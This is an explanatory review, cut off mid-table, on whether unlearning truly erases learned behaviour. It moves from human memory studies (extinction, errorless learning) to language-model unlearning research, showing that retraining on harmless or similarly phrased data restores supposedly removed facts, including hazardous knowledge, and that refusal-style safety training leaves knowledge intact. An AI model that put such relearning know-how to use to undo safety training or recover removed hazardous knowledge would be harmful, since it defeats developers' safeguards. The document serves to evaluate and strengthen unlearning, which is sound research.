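In *Erasing the engram*, Crossley, Ashby and Maddox (2013) tried to erase what volunteers had just learned. An engram is the physical trace of a memory. The volunteers sorted lines of different lengths and angles into four categories by pressing keys, and received feedback on whether they were right. The categories were hard to describe in words, so people learned them gradually, much as they learn a physical skill.

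In the next phase, the researchers made the feedback unreliable without telling the participants. One group was told "correct" at random on 25 per cent of trials, whichever key they pressed. According to standard theories of this kind of learning, that should have erased the skill. Unexpected feedback changes the connections between a stimulus and a response, and random feedback is often unexpected, so new random associations should have replaced the old ones.

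Accuracy fell almost to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers then restored accurate feedback. Half the participants relearned the original categories, and they did so faster than the first time. The other half had to learn new categories for the same lines, and they were slower than people learning from scratch, as one would expect if the old associations remained and interfered with the new ones.

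Another group received accurate feedback on a random quarter of the trials and random feedback on the rest. This group relearned the old categories about as fast as it had first learned them, and it learned new categories at about the same speed, so the old learning neither helped nor interfered.

People who received the partly accurate feedback were also told they were right more often than those who received the random feedback, and this alone might have made the difference. To test this, the researchers gave a third group entirely random feedback that was positive on 40 per cent of trials. The old learning survived in this group as well.

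Crossley and colleagues explain the results with a model of the striatum, a brain region involved in habits. In the model, certain neurons act as a gate. They pause in settings where responses lead to reward, and while they pause, the brain can use and change its learned associations. When feedback no longer depends on what a person does, the neurons stop pausing, and the brain can no longer use or change the old associations. If feedback is accurate on a quarter of trials, the gate stays partly open, so the random feedback on the other trials can overwrite the old associations.

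Crossley and colleagues argued in 2018 that unlearning requires the behaviour to disappear during the intervention, and people to learn both the old and the new categories at the original rate afterwards. The group given partly accurate feedback met the second requirement but not the first, because its accuracy stayed above 25 per cent. Some of that accuracy may have come from new learning on the accurate trials. In 2013, Crossley and colleagues claimed only "promising initial signs of success".

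The experiment is stronger than one that measures relearning alone because it also tested how people learned new categories. In relearning, two effects could have cancelled out. People could have kept the old associations, which would speed relearning, and also acquired random ones, which would slow it. But both sets of associations should have slowed the learning of new categories, and there was no such slowing.

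People may have kept the old associations but not used them when the accurate feedback returned. This possibility is harder to rule out, because unused associations would neither help with the old categories nor interfere with new ones.

The 2018 experiment used distraction to try to stop the brain from protecting old learning. If the brain uses working memory to detect random feedback, keeping working memory busy should prevent this protection. Participants sorted lines for 300 trials with accurate feedback, 400 with random feedback and 150 with accurate feedback again. For 150 to 350 of these trials, four of the five groups also had to remember a pair of numbers and then say which was larger in value or in printed size. Of 163 students, 119 performed well enough to be included in the analysis.

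The students who had the second task showed less savings when accurate feedback returned. Crossley and colleagues took this as evidence that distraction had allowed unlearning. However, nobody had to learn new categories, so random associations the students learned while distracted might have slowed relearning even if the original learning survived.

### Hélie's brain-imaging study

Hélie repeated the 2013 procedure with 40 students in a brain scanner, using categories that were easier to tell apart so that the experiment fitted into one session. Each student had 200 trials with accurate feedback, then 200 with altered feedback, then 200 with accurate feedback again. The altered feedback was random for 20 students and accurate on a quarter of trials for the other 20.

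Hélie compared each student's accuracy in the last 50 trials before the altered feedback with their accuracy in the first 50 trials after it. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant 7 percentage points in the partly accurate group, but the 3-point drop in the random group was not significant. He concluded that students who had received partly accurate feedback needed to relearn the categories, as in the 2013 experiment.

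The behavioural evidence is weaker than this suggests. The 4-point difference between the groups is only about 0.9 times its standard error (calculated from the published test statistics), so the groups may not have differed at all. The students with partly accurate feedback also did not return to their starting level. Accuracy across both groups had risen from 27 per cent in the first 50 trials to 43 per cent at the end of the first phase, so a loss of 7 points would leave this group at roughly 36 per cent. Some of the original learning therefore probably survived, unless the students relearned it from the accurate trials in the middle phase.

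The brain scans were also inconclusive. Hélie trained a computer program to identify the phase of the experiment from patterns of activity in the parietal lobe, a region involved in attention. Using activity in one part of this region, the program could distinguish the first phase from the second in the random group but not in the partly accurate group. This fits the gate model, in which people protect old learning only if their brains detect the change in feedback.

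But the program could distinguish the second phase from the third in both groups. If people inhibit a response only in the setting where they learned to stop, the old learning should have returned in both groups when they noticed that the setting had changed.

The first and third phases differed only in the partly accurate group, although the task was the same in both. These students may have lost what they learned and treated the task as new, or they may have retained it but failed to recognise that the original task had returned. Hélie could not tell which, and suggested that future experiments give each phase its own background colour so that people would know when they were back in the original situation.

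### What relearning speed can show

Hélie drew the general conclusion that erasing a skill must prevent fast relearning, because nothing remains to speed it up, but that slow relearning does not prove the skill was erased. Faster relearning than in a suitable control is therefore good evidence of retained learning. The same limits apply when researchers retrain a language model to see whether it still has an old behaviour.

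*Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation* examines why people can be slower to relearn an adjustment to their reaching movements. Participants learned to adjust their reaches in response to a visual error, went through a "washout" phase meant to return their reaches to normal, and then learned the same adjustment again. In the first experiment, washout included 110 reaches to each target with feedback that differed from the original error, and participants adapted less the second time. In the second experiment, 44 people made the same number of reaches without feedback, and the reduction disappeared. The slower relearning therefore came from what participants experienced during washout, not from a loss of sensitivity to the error or of the ability to adapt.

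It is equally unclear why a learned adjustment has disappeared before any retraining begins. Kitago, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Unlearning versus savings in visuomotor adaptation*, point out that people may have gone back to their habitual movements without forgetting the adjustment.

Researchers can sometimes look more directly for a forgotten memory. In the mouse study *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, researchers artificially activated the brain cells that had stored the memory of an object. Mice that had forgotten the object then remembered it. A brief reminder before the test also helped them remember.

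## Errors that stick in memory, and the learning rules that explain them

In research on human memory, an error is a wrong answer that the learner produces, such as calling a new neighbour Peter when his name is Paul. Psychologists who work with people with memory loss have found that the wrong answer can come back, even though somebody usually supplies the right one straight away.

### The word-completion experiment

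Baddeley and Wilson (1994), in *When implicit learning fails*, taught words to people with amnesia, healthy older people and healthy young people. They gave each person the first letters of a word, such as AR, which many words could complete. In the errorless condition, the experimenter immediately said that the word was ARTIST. In the guessing condition, participants guessed words such as ARCHES before hearing the answer. Middleton and Schwartz, in *Errorless Learning and Spaced Retrieval in Cognitive Rehabilitation*, explain that the procedure guaranteed mistakes, for example by switching the answer if someone guessed it. Nine test trials followed.

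The review *Memory rehabilitation* by Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022) reports that all three groups learned better when they did not guess, and that the people with amnesia gained the most. All 16 of them did better in the errorless condition.

Baddeley and Wilson's explanation relies on the distinction between explicit and implicit memory. *Explicit memory* is conscious recollection of an earlier event. *Implicit memory* is any effect of an earlier event that does not require conscious recollection. For example, a word comes to mind more easily if a person has recently said it, an effect called priming. Amnesia damages explicit memory but leaves implicit memory largely intact.

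Implicit memory cannot mark an answer as wrong. A healthy person who sees AR again may think of both ARCHES and ARTIST, but remembers that ARCHES was the wrong guess. A person with amnesia may also think of both words, but has no way to choose between them. Baddeley and Wilson proposed that eliminating errors is one of the main functions of explicit memory, and their analysis of the wrong words participants produced during the test fitted this explanation.

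### The dispute over explicit memory

In 1998 Hunkin and colleagues argued that the advantage of errorless learning comes from whatever explicit memory a patient has left. They trained people much as Baddeley and Wilson had, then tested them in two ways. In one test, people completed a word fragment such as – – T – S –, which can be done without recollecting anything. In the other, they saw a word's first two letters, such as AR, and tried to recall the word from the training. Errorless learning helped only on the second test.

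Page, Wilson and colleagues, in *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*, point out that the fragment test could not have detected the effect. Neither ARCHES nor ARROWS fits – – T – S –, so the result could not depend on how strongly the earlier guesses had stuck in memory. They also argue that if a patient's explicit memory is good enough to tell errors from answers, errors should do no harm. If it brings both words to mind without telling them apart, it is doing just what implicit memory does.

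Page and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 23 people with memory impairments learned 12 words by guessing and 12 without guessing, about a week apart. Nine of them had such severe impairments that they could recall nothing of a short story after a delay. For half the words in each set, the experimenters asked for the first word that came to mind. The severely impaired group produced an average of 0.8 of the six words after guessing and 2.2 after errorless learning. For the other half, they asked people to remember the word they had written down, and the averages were 0.7 and 1.9. The 14 people with moderate impairments scored somewhat higher than the severely impaired group after errorless learning but benefited from it in the same way.

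The second experiment tested memory for errors. After the training, participants looked at a list and said which words they had written down earlier. The list included the correct words they had written, some of the wrong guesses they had only spoken, and unrelated new words. The severely impaired group accepted 78 per cent of the correct words, 50 per cent of their own errors and 9 per cent of the new words. The moderately impaired group accepted 89, 76 and 11 per cent, respectively.

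A wrong guess begins with the same two letters as the right answer, so it might have seemed familiar for that reason, even if making the error left no trace. To control for this, Page and colleagues showed participants, after errorless training, wrong guesses that somebody else had made for the same words. The severely impaired group accepted 26 per cent of these and the moderately impaired group 37 per cent, far fewer than of their own errors. However, a person's own guesses are words that come easily to that person, so they might have felt more familiar even if the person had never said them.

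Page and colleagues also tested how well people remembered the context in which they had seen a word. Participants rated some words for pleasantness and others for how easy they were to picture, and later had to say which kind of rating they had given each word. The severely impaired group was right for 46 of 77 words, which is not reliably better than chance. Healthy people of similar age to the moderately impaired group were right for 112 of 123. People with almost no memory of the context still learned better without errors, which is strong evidence that implicit memory is enough to produce the effect.

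### Later trials, including dementia

Errorless learning does not have an advantage on every task. Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2000), in *A comparison of errorless and trial and error learning methods*, report nine experiments with people who had memory impairments after a brain injury. Errorless methods helped them learn names when the test supplied the first letter, but did not help them learn routes or program an electronic organiser, tasks that require explicit recall of new associations. People with more severe amnesia benefited more.

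Middleton and Schwartz argue that the early experiments exaggerated the harm done by errors, because no therapist would press a patient for three guesses at a word or change the answer after a correct guess. They also note that the benefit of errorless training may not last. In the 1998 experiments by Hunkin and colleagues, patients forgot a significant amount over 48 hours after errorless training but not after training with errors. Studies comparing the two methods in aphasia, a language disorder, found no systematic harm from errors during treatment.

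Results in dementia are mixed. *The benefits of errorless learning in mild cognitive impairment* (Roberts, 2013) combined small studies with 110 participants in total, most of whom had Alzheimer's disease. Errorless learning had a moderate advantage of 0.65 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.89), but six of the studies found no significant effect on their own. Roberts then tested 11 people with mild cognitive impairment on a list of words and found no significant advantage for errorless learning.

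A much larger trial also found none. Voigt-Radloff, de Werd and colleagues (2017), in *Structured relearning of activities of daily living in dementia*, randomly assigned 161 people with mild to moderate dementia to errorless or trial-and-error training. In nine one-hour home visits, therapists taught each person two useful tasks, such as making a telephone call. In the errorless group, the therapist demonstrated each step and stepped in before the patient could make a mistake. In the other group, the patient tried alone for the first ten minutes, then the therapist asked questions and eventually gave instructions.

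Raters scored videos of the tasks from 1 to 7 without knowing which training each patient had received. Sixteen weeks into the trial, the errorless group had risen from 3.0 to 4.4 on the first task and the trial-and-error group from 3.5 to 4.1, but the difference between the groups was not significant. After 26 weeks, the errorless group scored 3.8 and the trial-and-error group 4.0.

The trial is good evidence that therapists do not have to avoid every error, but weaker evidence about whether errors stick in memory. It used videos to measure how well patients performed a task, not whether they repeated particular mistakes from training. Both groups also received structured help, and Voigt-Radloff and colleagues suggest that this help and the practical nature of the tasks may have made learning easier whether or not patients made errors.

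### Corrected errors in healthy people

A person who can remember being wrong may learn more from trying to answer than from being told the answer. Middleton and Schwartz describe a 2003 experiment by Pashler and colleagues in which people studied Eskimo words with their English translations and then tried twice to recall each translation. If they failed, they saw the correct answer. The longer the gap between the two attempts, the more often people failed on the second, but the better they did the next day.

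The failures may not have caused the improvement. Some were probably blanks rather than wrong answers, and the harder successes may also have helped. Pashler's participants were also trying to retrieve something they had studied, while a first guess at a word beginning with AR is arbitrary. This may be one reason guessing did not help even the healthy people in Baddeley and Wilson's experiment.

Correction can also wear off. In 2011 Butler, Fazio and Marsh asked people general knowledge questions, showed them the correct answers and tested them again either immediately or a week later. People were more likely to correct errors they had made confidently than errors they had been unsure of. But after a week they had forgotten some of the corrections, and the confident errors were then more likely to return than the unsure ones.

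The correction had apparently added a new answer without deleting the old one. Many of the confident errors were probably beliefs people held before the experiment, so their return shows that an established belief can survive a correction that seems to have worked, not that saying a wrong answer aloud makes it stick. The survival of an established belief is closer to the situation of a safety-trained model, whose unsafe behaviour also came before the correction.

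### Two rules for changing a connection

*Hebbian learning*, a simple theory named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, explains how an error could strengthen itself. In this theory, connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together, so responding to a stimulus makes the same pattern of activity more likely the next time, whether or not the response was correct. *A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training* attributes the theory's use in this field to Fillingham and colleagues.

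The theory can be written as a formula. Let x be the strength of a cue, y the strength of the response, and w the weight of the connection between them. The Hebbian rule changes the weight by

Δw = ηxy

where η (eta) is the learning rate, a small positive number. The formula contains nothing about the correct answer, so it strengthens any response the learner makes.

An *error-correcting* rule compares the response with a target, t:

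Δw = ηx(t − y)

If the response is stronger than the target, the bracket is negative and the weight falls.

Suppose the cue is present at full strength (x = 1), the response is as strong as the weight (y = w), and the response is wrong, so its target is 0. If the weight starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, each error multiplies the weight by 1.2 under the Hebbian rule and by 0.8 under the error-correcting rule.

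| | Hebbian rule | Error-correcting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After one error | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| After two errors | 0.720 | 0.320 |
| After three errors | 0.864 | 0.256 |

The same three mistakes make the response much stronger under one rule and halve its strength under the other. In Baddeley and Wilson's account, a person with amnesia learns somewhat as in the first column. The right answer also grows stronger when the experimenter supplies it, but it has to compete with the strengthened errors.

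AI models learn by the second kind of rule. Developers train them by *gradient descent*, the usual way of lowering a model's loss, or error. If y = wx and the loss is half the squared difference between target and response, ½(t − y)², then the slope of the loss with respect to w is −x(t − y). A small step down the slope changes the weight by ηx(t − y), which is the error-correcting rule. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that this gradual, error-driven adjustment underlies a wide range of modern AI, from language models to game-playing programs.

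The amnesia experiments therefore do not transfer directly to AI models. A model that gives an unsafe answer in training and receives a correction becomes less likely to repeat it. But if developers train a model to imitate a set of answers that includes its own mistakes, gradient descent strengthens those mistakes, because they are part of the training target.

### How an error-correcting rule leaves half a response behind

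Training can weaken a response without removing it. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn from errors. Under this rule, all the cues present together contribute to a single prediction, and they share the correction when it is wrong. Sharing the correction can protect an old association from being unlearned.

In a hypothetical example, an animal has learned to respond to a tone, which has a weight of 1. An experimenter moves the animal to a new box, which has a weight of 0, and plays the tone without any reward. The response equals the sum of the two weights, so it starts at 1. Because there is no reward, the target is now 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first trial lowers each weight by 0.2, to 0.8 for the tone and −0.2 for the box, and the response falls to 0.6. After a second trial, the tone is at 0.68, the box is at −0.32,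 and the response is 0.36.

Both weights always fall by the same amount, so the tone's weight stays exactly 1 higher than the box's. Learning stops when the weights add up to 0, with the tone at +0.5 and the box at −0.5, and the animal no longer responds in the new box. But if the experimenter plays the tone in a place with a weight of 0, the animal responds at half its original strength. This resembles renewal in real animals. The box has become inhibitory, much as Pavlov thought an unrewarded stimulus would.

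The figure of one half comes from assuming that the animal learns about the tone and the box equally fast. If it learned about the box only a quarter as fast, the tone would keep a weight of 0.2. If the new place had three separate features, each as noticeable as the tone, the tone would keep 0.75. The more the extinction setting differs from other places, the more of the old association can survive.

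The example also shows that a relearning test can miss an association that survives extinction. Suppose the experimenter starts rewarding the response to the tone again in the extinction box. The trained animal's two weights add up to 0, as they would in an animal that had never learned about the tone or the box. The rule then gives both animals the same corrections, so they learn at exactly the same speed, even though the trained animal still has half of the old association. In a neutral place, the trained animal would start with a response of 0.5 and the untrained one with 0.

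Real animals often relearn quickly even in the setting where extinction happened, which this simple rule cannot explain. They must keep more than two weights, or change how fast they learn. A neural network also has far more than two weights, and they do not all change equally. The arithmetic therefore shows that error correction can leave a trace, but not how much of one a particular animal or AI model will keep.

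### Extinction and renewal in small transformers

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, applied tests from animal learning to attention, the part of a language model that relates each new word in a text to the earlier ones. Attention is central to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. The standard version, softmax attention, keeps all the earlier words available. Some versions that need less computation instead compress those words into a single table of numbers, which the model updates with each new word.

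The versions that need less computation differ in how they update the table. One kind, which Qiao identifies with Hebbian learning, adds each new pairing of a cue and an outcome to the table. Another, DeltaNet, calculates the outcome the table predicts for the cue, then stores only the difference between that prediction and the actual outcome. Qiao proved that its formula is the same as Rescorla and Wagner's. The Hebbian version here pairs the cue with the outcome that follows, not with the learner's own response, so the old association stays the same if no outcome follows. In the amnesia example, by contrast, each error made the old association stronger.

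Qiao trained small networks of each kind on general tasks that required them to learn associations from their input. To test extinction, he presented a cue without the outcome it had predicted. The response fell by 94.2 per cent in networks with softmax attention, by 13.9 per cent in those with DeltaNet's rule and by less than 0.4 per cent in the Hebbian networks.

The softmax networks still had the original pairing available when they stopped responding, although they might seem to have forgotten the most. When Qiao tested renewal by returning them to the setting in which they had first learned the association, their response rose by about 39 to 44 per cent. Networks that kept a single table showed almost no recovery, with a rise of at most 0.29 per cent. The size of the initial drop was therefore a poor guide to how much the softmax networks had lost.

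Another test paired the old cue with a different outcome. Afterwards, 6.5 per cent of the first association remained in the DeltaNet networks, compared with 67.6 per cent in the softmax networks and 68.9 per cent in the Hebbian ones. DeltaNet overwrites the old association when the same cue is paired with a new outcome, while the other two keep much of it alongside the new one.

Qiao also proved that under DeltaNet's rule, an extinguished response cannot return if every input after extinction is unrelated to the cue. This is consistent with the example of the tone and the box, where the response returned because the animal had learned about the two together and the later test left out the box.

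All these results concern what a network learns from the text in front of it, without changing its weights. Qiao states that the comparison with conditioning does not cover the slow training that sets the weights. Safety fine-tuning is part of that slow training, so renewal in softmax attention is not evidence that fine-tuned models keep their old behaviour. Researchers have to examine the lasting changes that fine-tuning makes inside a model to find out whether they do.

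### Simple rules that persist in people and networks

Gradient descent can also fail to correct an early habit because the network has learned to ignore the information that would reveal the mistake. In the error-correcting formula, a weight changes in proportion to x, the activity feeding into it. The activity that carries an ignored feature is close to zero, so the correction is also close to zero, however wrong the answer is.

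*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 207 people and 207 small neural networks. The people learned to sort pictures of bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differed in body pattern, antennae and wings, which gave eight combinations. A rule based on one feature, such as the wings, classified six of them correctly. The other two were exceptions, which people could identify only by also looking at the other features.

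Each person completed 240 trials with feedback and then a test without it. For each person, the researchers used gradient descent to train a network on the same sequence of bugs that person saw. They divided the people into three groups. In the first, a quarter of the bugs were exceptions throughout. The second group saw only rule-following bugs at first, with exceptions rising to half by the end. For the third, exceptions started at half and fell to none.

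People and networks tended to learn the simple rule first. In the steady mixture, people classified only 44 per cent of the exceptions correctly in the first block of trials, which is worse than guessing and suggests that they were applying the rule to them. Many still used only the rule at the final test.

| Order of training | People using only the simple rule at test | Networks using only the simple rule at test |
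|---|---|---|
| Steady mixture | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Exceptions increasing | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Exceptions decreasing | 56.9% | 58.3% |

The steady mixture is the clearest evidence that an early rule can persist, because people and networks saw exceptions throughout. The high figures in the last row probably have another cause. These learners saw fewer and fewer exceptions, and Rubruck and colleagues think the learners may have forgotten or overwritten what they had learned about the exceptions.

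The networks resemble people partly because the researchers tried many learning rates and amounts of random noise and chose the combination that best matched human accuracy. Still, the networks' strategies resembled those of people trained in the same order more closely than would be expected if the researchers had assigned the networks to the three groups at random.

Starting with the simple rule did not by itself prevent people from learning the exceptions. In the group that saw more and more exceptions, 87.5 per cent of people were using only the rule in the second block of trials, but by the fifth, 70.8 per cent had learned the exceptions as well. Rubruck and colleagues explain this from the networks' internal activity. The networks at first compressed their representations of the bugs, discarding differences irrelevant to the simple rule, and the growing number of exceptions helped them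 recover those differences.

The simple rule was still right for three quarters of the bugs overall, so nobody had reason to give it up entirely. The experiment therefore shows that a habit can resist correction, but it doesn't show that one can survive after disappearing from behaviour. The nearest equivalent in safety training is a model that learns a broad rule, such as answering every request, and then sees too few examples of requests it should refuse.

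## Retraining tests on AI models

Researchers can retrain an AI model to look for savings, as psychologists do with people. In both cases, slow relearning does not prove that the earlier learning was removed.

### How to calculate savings

Savings are easiest to express in training steps, each of which is one update of the model's parameters. The treated model is the one that acquired a behaviour and then went through training to remove it. It and a never-trained control receive the same retraining until they reach the same level of performance:

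savings = (steps for the control − steps for the treated model) ÷ steps for the control

If the control needs 1,000 steps and the treated model needs 200, savings are (1,000 − 200) ÷ 1,000, or 80 per cent. If both need 1,000, savings are zero. If the treated model needs 1,250, savings are −25 per cent, perhaps because the removal training left something that interferes with relearning.

A large language model can learn many new tasks in 200 steps because it already has a good command of language and related subjects. If the control needed only 220 steps, savings would be 9 per cent, and most of the treated model's speed would come from general ability rather than a residue.

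A proper control is usually too expensive for a large model. According to Shankar and colleagues, researchers mostly compare a new unlearning method with older ones instead, and differences in procedure make even these comparisons difficult. Researchers can avoid the expense by teaching a model invented facts and using the model from before that training as the control. Another way is to test the model on facts that the retraining could not have taught it.

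### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested models on facts left out of the retraining. They distrusted relearning time as a measure because nobody had a reliable baseline for how many steps would indicate that some information remained.

Researchers tested unlearning with facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If accuracy on the remaining fifth rose, the model's parameters must still have contained those answers, because the retraining could not have supplied them.

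The experiments applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One combined gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text. Another, RMU, disturbed the model's internal activity when it processed the unwanted material. The third trained the model on wrong answers. The unwanted facts included dates from the 20th century, facts from academic subjects and hazardous knowledge, and the model had learned all of them in its original training.

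When unlearning did little damage to a model's other knowledge, retraining brought the model's accuracy to at least 88 per cent of what the original model reached after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning was not much more effective. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25 per cent, but accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining.

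The 88 per cent is a ratio of accuracies, not a measure of savings, and it would not fall to zero even if the facts were completely removed. The questions were multiple choice, and a model that guesses among four answers is right 25 per cent of the time. If the original model scored 70 per cent, for instance, guessing alone would give a ratio of about 36 per cent. The 88 per cent is still far too high for guessing to explain it.

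Deeb and Roger got a different result when they used an extra round of training to teach the model invented people's birth years. The ratio was below 35 per cent after unlearning by gradient ascent or by training on wrong answers, but it remained high after RMU. A model that had never learned the birth years scored at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, so if the original model scored close to 100 per cent, a ratio below 35 per cent is roughly what complete removal would produce. Deeb and Roger suspected that the extra training had made only superficial changes, which were easy to reverse.

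Deeb and Roger also checked whether the test could detect knowledge they knew was still there. They taught the birthdays to a model by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied the unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on some of the birthdays quickly raised it to 83 per cent on the others. However, they expect the test to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the rest.

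### Later criticism and extensions

Retraining tests and criticism of them have both since become common. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that some tests put so much new information into a model that they may re-teach what it had lost, and that others rely on spurious correlations. Published results may therefore make unlearning look better or worse than it is. Feng and colleagues recommend that a test add as little information as possible and account for the task used to measure the model.

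Re-teaching is a concern even in recent work. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They used several unlearning methods to make a model forget the faces of three celebrities, then retrained it on pictures of the same kind or on different but related data. They concluded that many of the methods hide knowledge without fully removing it. But the original model, before unlearning, supplied the answers used in retraining, so retraining on pictures of the same celebrities could have taught the names again.

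### Sentence form and the return of forgotten names

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) investigated why retraining on harmless data can bring back forgotten facts that the data do not contain. They trained a language model on 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 for each, and then used unlearning to try to make it forget ten of the authors.

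The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. An answer counted as recovered only if it contained the exact name, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. No model would produce such a name by guessing, so a control matters less here than in a multiple-choice test.

The researchers retrained some copies of the unlearned model on other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. They retrained other copies on questions about the full names of authors whose details the unlearning was supposed to preserve. These questions used nearly the same words as the test questions.

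Retraining on questions of the same form restored far more of the forgotten names than retraining on questions about the same authors. In one comparison, the model gave 80 per cent of the names after 23 steps on questions of the same form, but none after 47 steps on questions about the same authors, even though some of those questions contained the missing names. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were at most ten names to recover, but the difference is large.

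Yoon and colleagues traced this to phrases that the answers shared, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning had made these phrases much less likely while affecting the names less. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90 per cent of the time, without any retraining. The names were still in the model, and retraining on other authors had restored the phrases that led to them.

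Researchers had concluded from an earlier benchmark that forgotten material returns mainly when the retraining data are on the same topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that the benchmark's data sets differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. When they gave each model the same number of steps and recorded its best score, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler text restored answers about as well as text about the books.

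The filler text also shows a weakness in their explanation. They measured similarity of form by the number of character changes needed to turn one sentence into another. By this measure, the filler was about as similar to the Harry Potter questions as the text about the books was, but it hardly shares their grammar, so almost any further training may have been enough to disturb the unlearning. The evidence from the invented authors is stronger, because the name questions were also more similar to the test by two grammar-based measures.

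Yoon and colleagues also compared unlearning with safety training. They trained some models to say that they did not know the names, or to prefer a refusal to the real answer. These models stopped giving the names sooner than the unlearned models did. But when retrained on name questions about other authors, they recovered nearly all the names within a few steps, while the unlearned models recovered fewer.

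The retraining rewarded real answers to the kind of question that safety training had taught the model to refuse, so it is unsurprising that the refusals disappeared. More importantly, the model gave the correct names again even though the retraining data did not include them. Safety training had changed whether the model would give the names but had left its knowledge of them largely intact.

Rewording the questions first made unlearning much more effective. The researchers used another language model to rephrase each name question in many ways, so that unlearning could not succeed only by making one phrase less likely. After 50 steps of this unlearning, neither retraining on the name questions nor supplying the beginning of the answer brought back any of the names. The model also kept more of its knowledge of the other authors than it did after ordinary unlearning.

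### A forgotten language in speech models

Most of these experiments measure a model's accuracy after retraining, not how many training steps it saves compared with a matched control. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) measured these savings directly in speech recognition models. They wanted to know why people adopted abroad as young children can relearn the sounds of their birth language unusually fast, even when they remember none of the language.

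In one experiment, researchers trained models on German speech and then switched them abruptly to French. The models then predicted the next piece of a French word with 93.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for models trained only on French. Their German accuracy fell to 25.9 per cent, about the same as when the researchers replaced the real sound with scrambled input. The researchers measured German accuracy by connecting the part of the model that processes sound to the original German part that turns it into text, so some of the apparent loss may have come from a mismatch between the two parts.

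The researchers then trained the models on German again. Those that had once known German reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models that had learned only French. This reduction is the savings defined by the formula above.

A second set of control models learned English before French. The models with early German needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than these controls, so simply having learned an earlier language cannot explain most of the savings. Based on the two percentages, the English-trained models were only about 2 per cent faster than the French-only ones.

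To find where the savings came from, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between models that had been trained on German early and models that had not. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the first four of the twelve layers that process sound. These layers respond to basic features of sound, which later layers combine into the distinct sounds of a language. The model had therefore mainly kept some of the basic sound features it learned from German, and little of what later layers had built from them.

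The English-trained models also show why internal traces need a functional test. When they processed German speech, their early layers resembled a German model's almost as much as those of the models with early German did, and the difference was too small to be reliable. Both groups had a trace of early learning, but only the models with early German relearned the language substantially faster, while the English-trained models saved hardly any steps.

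### Savings for a single fact

Relearning can also be faster because a model is familiar with the names, the vocabulary or the type of question. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) separated these explanations by giving copies of a small language model different histories with the same invented facts.

In one example, one copy of the model learned that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium. A control copy learned a different fact about Myrorak and that zoridium was the element of something else, so its training included both words but never linked them. A third copy learned a wrong element for Myrorak. All three then trained on the same stream of unrelated new facts, which made the original ones fade. Zhou rotated the facts among the copies so that each fact appeared in every role.

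When Zhou retrained the copies on the correct facts, those that had learned the facts before needed about 0.69 fewer steps than the controls. Zhou divided this difference by the number of steps needed to learn a completely new fact, just under four, to get savings of about 18 per cent. This figure is not strictly comparable with the speech result because Zhou did not divide by the number of steps the controls needed.

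Copies that had learned a wrong answer were no faster than the controls, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the savings. However, the wrong answer may have interfered with relearning and cancelled out a benefit from practice.

The main difficulty is that the copies had not forgotten the facts completely. When retraining began, they still favoured the correct answer more than the controls did, and this head start was larger than the gain in relearning that Zhou measured. The gain remained after statistical adjustments for the head start, but the adjustments may not have fully removed its effect. When Zhou tried to remove the head start by overwriting the facts more aggressively, the model stopped working properly.

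Zhou had also planned to treat two models as equivalent if a measure of the difference between their answers fell below 0.03. But even models with the same training history, differing only in random details of training, were about 0.04 apart, so no realistic comparison could have passed. Any test of whether a treated model is indistinguishable from a never-trained one has the same problem, and researchers need several controls to measure how much such models normally differ.

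### Unlearning methods that resist retraining

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, investigated why retraining undoes unlearning so easily. They separated a model's internal activity into a few dominant directions, which account for most of the variation between texts, and many minor ones, which account for the rest. Existing unlearning methods mainly changed the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of those changes.

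By treating the effects of training as approximately linear, Xiao and colleagues derived a formula for the share of a change that retraining reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variation along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. If cσ²T equals 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses about 95 per cent of the change along it. For a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the same retraining reverses only about 3 per cent.

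Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning objective so that training acts mainly on the minor ones. It works best with an earlier method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant directions from each parameter update. Xiao and colleagues tested both with Deeb and Roger's procedure. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining when they added MCU and CIR to an unlearning method called MLP Breaking.

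| Method | Historical dates | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
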